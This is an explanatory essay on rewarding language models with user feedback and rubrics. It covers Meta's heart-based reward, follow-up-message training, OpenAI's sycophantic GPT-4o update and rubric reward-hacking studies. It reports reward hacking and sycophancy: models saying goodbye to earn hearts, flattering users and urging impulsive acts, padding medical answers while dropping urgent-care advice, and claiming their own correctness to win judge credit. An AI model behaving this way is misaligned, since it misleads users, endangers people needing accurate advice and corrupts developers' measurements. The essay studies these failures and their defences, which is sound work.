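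Preference training also changed how InstructGPT answered questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward humility. Real users aren't given such instructions, which is one reason to learn from their feedback directly.

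### Hearts as a reward

Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can put a heart on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over other signals because hearts were easy to interpret and correlated with users returning. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

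Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so Han and colleagues assembled a million examples in which a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. None of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the correlation is evidence that the score can help choose between models, but not that training on it would work.

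The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also used a reward for predicted hearts. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
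| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts is real, at least for the larger weight, where the margin of error puts it between 19% and 37%. But hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model maintained its helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in its helpfulness score. That score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so it is also a proxy, and the fall does not prove that users got less help.

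People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the larger weight sometimes did so on every turn. In one example, a user said hello and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a causal Goodhart effect, because a goodbye can accompany a satisfying conversation without making it satisfying.

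Heart reactions are also a poor measure of accuracy. The reward model was poor at separating factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone, but that tone doesn't help someone who is checking a tax rule.

A missing heart is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that such signals generally contain no definite negatives and suffer from selection bias. Most of the 999 replies without a heart were probably not bad, and people who like to send hearts may want a different chatbot from people who never do.

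### Learning from what users type next

A user's next message can be much more specific feedback than a heart. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no.

Their method has the model reconsider its answer with the complaint in view. For each token in the original answer, it calculates

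log [p(token | conversation and next message) / p(token | conversation)]

Training makes a token more likely if the log of its new probability divided by its old one is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model first gave the token "water" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.05 with the user's complaint in its context. The result is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so the model learns to stop after "YES". If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

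The team trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which users had reacted to the answers. The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and also lost a little on difficult prompts.

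Using ordinary SFT to train Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot answers in these conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the answers came from older models, and users were dissatisfied at some point in more than half of the conversations.

The training signal in these results came from users, but the evidence that it worked comes from benchmarks and AI judges. There is reason for caution, because an earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found that using the content of people's feedback helped on short test questions but not on WildBench's longer, more realistic ones.

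The method also could not use about 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations, because they ended after one answer. Presumably some of those users had got what they needed and others had given up, so the missing follow-ups might be the ones that matter most. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

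### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

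OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

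Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 9.2 to 8.7. If a second change then adds as many points to each reply as the ratings did, the flattering reply wins by 11.4 to 10.4, although either change alone would have left the honest reply ahead.

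Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's offline tests were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

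The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in such tests, and the new reward trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result on that measure was therefore likely whether the answers had become more useful or only more agreeable. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have needed a measure that was not used in training.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

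OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It committed to blocking a release over concerns such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results are good. This gives testers' judgement a formal role, but someone still has to decide when a tester's vague unease justifies delaying a product.

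Neither account gives figures for the ratings or the weights, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so they are better evidence that such a reward can change a model's personality, while the OpenAI case is more useful for showing that such a change can get through a large company's tests.

User approval is also a proxy, because people, like Arena's voters, rate a reply before they learn whether its advice was good. Approval is closer to what users want than a multiple-choice score is, so it is probably easier to mistake for the goal.

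### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also turn rubrics like HealthBench's into rewards, which can cover accuracy and safety as well as what people like. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, based on a reference answer. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

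Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind: naming the right diagnosis, explaining the evidence, mentioning rarer possibilities, and not recommending a useless drug. An answer that only names the diagnosis and avoids the useless drug scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66%. An answer that gets the diagnosis wrong but meets the other three criteria gets the same score.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench questions and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. They got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

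| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added about 12. HealthBench also scores by rubric, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of scoring. But a model trained on separate science questions also improved on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, scoring up to 7% higher in relative terms than one trained with a judge that had no rubric.

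He et al. applied the idea to instruction following. They trained one model to write rubrics and another to check answers, using examples from human experts. With this reward, Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 percentage points on their own benchmark, AdvancedIF, and also improved on IFEval. The trained checker worked better than an ordinary AI judge.

They also had to add criteria against cheating, because models learned to raise their scores by including long assessments of their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes the same problem, with answers gaining credit by claiming to be correct. At one stage of that training, all eight answers to the same prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric score could not be used to tell good answers from bad ones.

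A more serious problem can arise even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using the weighted sum as the reward. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Its answers also became four times as long. The model wrote almost 11,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

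The researchers traced this to the way the reward added up points. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the most important advice and mentioning more items.

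Their remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has five equal criteria. Two are about assessment (asking the baby's age and checking the temperature) and three are about what to do (saying when to see a doctor urgently, giving fluids and dressing the baby lightly). An answer that omits only the advice about the doctor scores 80% if the points are added separately and 40% if they are grouped. Each group also has a failure clause, which removes the group's credit if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care.

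With this reward, the model scored 35.0 on HealthBench and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores were better than with the weighted sum, but the second was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary SFT on example answers avoided the collapse and gave a similar HealthBench score, but lowered the score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 65.2 to 59.5. AI judges did all the marking on the physicians' criteria, so the size of the loss for a real patient is unknown. The problem also depended on the subject. In writing and general dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model.

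*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points to another cause, the rubrics' emphasis on what an answer should include, which it also found in HealthBench. In its training data, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind who saw no rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Adding negative criteria can only partly solve this, because nobody can list every way an answer might mislead.

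### Which part of the user's intent each reward covers

The nurse who wants a cover letter of under 200 words is a useful test case for comparing these rewards.

| Training signal | What it can pick up about the letter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks constraints | Whether it has fewer than 200 words | Whether it is any good |
| Comparisons by paid labellers | Clarity, tone and obvious mistakes | Facts about this nurse and this hospital |
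| Hearts and thumbs ratings | Whether the nurse was pleased on reading it | Faults the nurse did not notice, and the views of people who never react |
| Follow-up messages | Specific complaints, such as an invented qualification | Faults the nurse did not notice, and the views of people who leave |
| Rubrics | Every quality that someone thought to list | Every quality that nobody listed |

None of these signals shows whether the nurse got an interview. A developer could reward a longer-term outcome, such as whether people return to the service, but people may return to things that are bad for them. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a company may want to maximise the time users spend on its platform when the users don't want that.

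Developers combine training signals because each misses different things. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which program-checked rewards and rubrics together did better than either alone. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 on program-checked rewards and then on preferences. For the smaller model, they added a last stage that moves its behaviour towards a published charter of principles.

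How developers combine rewards matters as much as which ones they choose. If they add the rewards together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, as with the medical advice and the flattering reply. Developers can prevent this by giving a reward only when a condition is met. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start. Similarly, CALIF gives its bonus only if an answer meets at least one constraint. However, a model that rarely meets the condition gets little guidance on how to improve.

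### Limits on optimisation

Developers can also limit how strongly a model optimizes an imperfect reward. The simplest method is a larger KL penalty, but it worked poorly in the recent experiments, as it had for InstructGPT. In the medical experiment, it restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when the model had almost stopped learning.

To stop training when the model performs best, a developer needs a measure other than the training reward. When *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with a weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, while the training judge's scores were still rising.

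The paper proposes a warning signal that takes little compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric rewards, the likelihoods with and without the rubric move closer together. With a weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time the scores from a panel of three stronger judges stopped improving. In all four main training runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

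This signal can reveal that a judge has become too generous, but not that the rubric is incomplete. With a strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have kept training even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the common defences. If three reward models score an answer 9, 8 and 2, the developer can use the lowest score, so that an answer needs a high score from all three to earn a high reward. This guards against errors that only some of the models make. If all three learned from labellers who liked long answers, they will probably all overrate long answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea to rubrics by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that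 the model does not keep training on the same list.

Fresh comparisons add information about what people want, which neither method does. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic divided their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. They optimised a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. The team also collected new comparisons of its latest models and retrained about once a week. Paid raters preferred the resulting models, and a controlled experiment with the same amount of data supported the benefit of fresh comparisons. The drawback is that people have to keep judging answers for as long as the developer keeps training.
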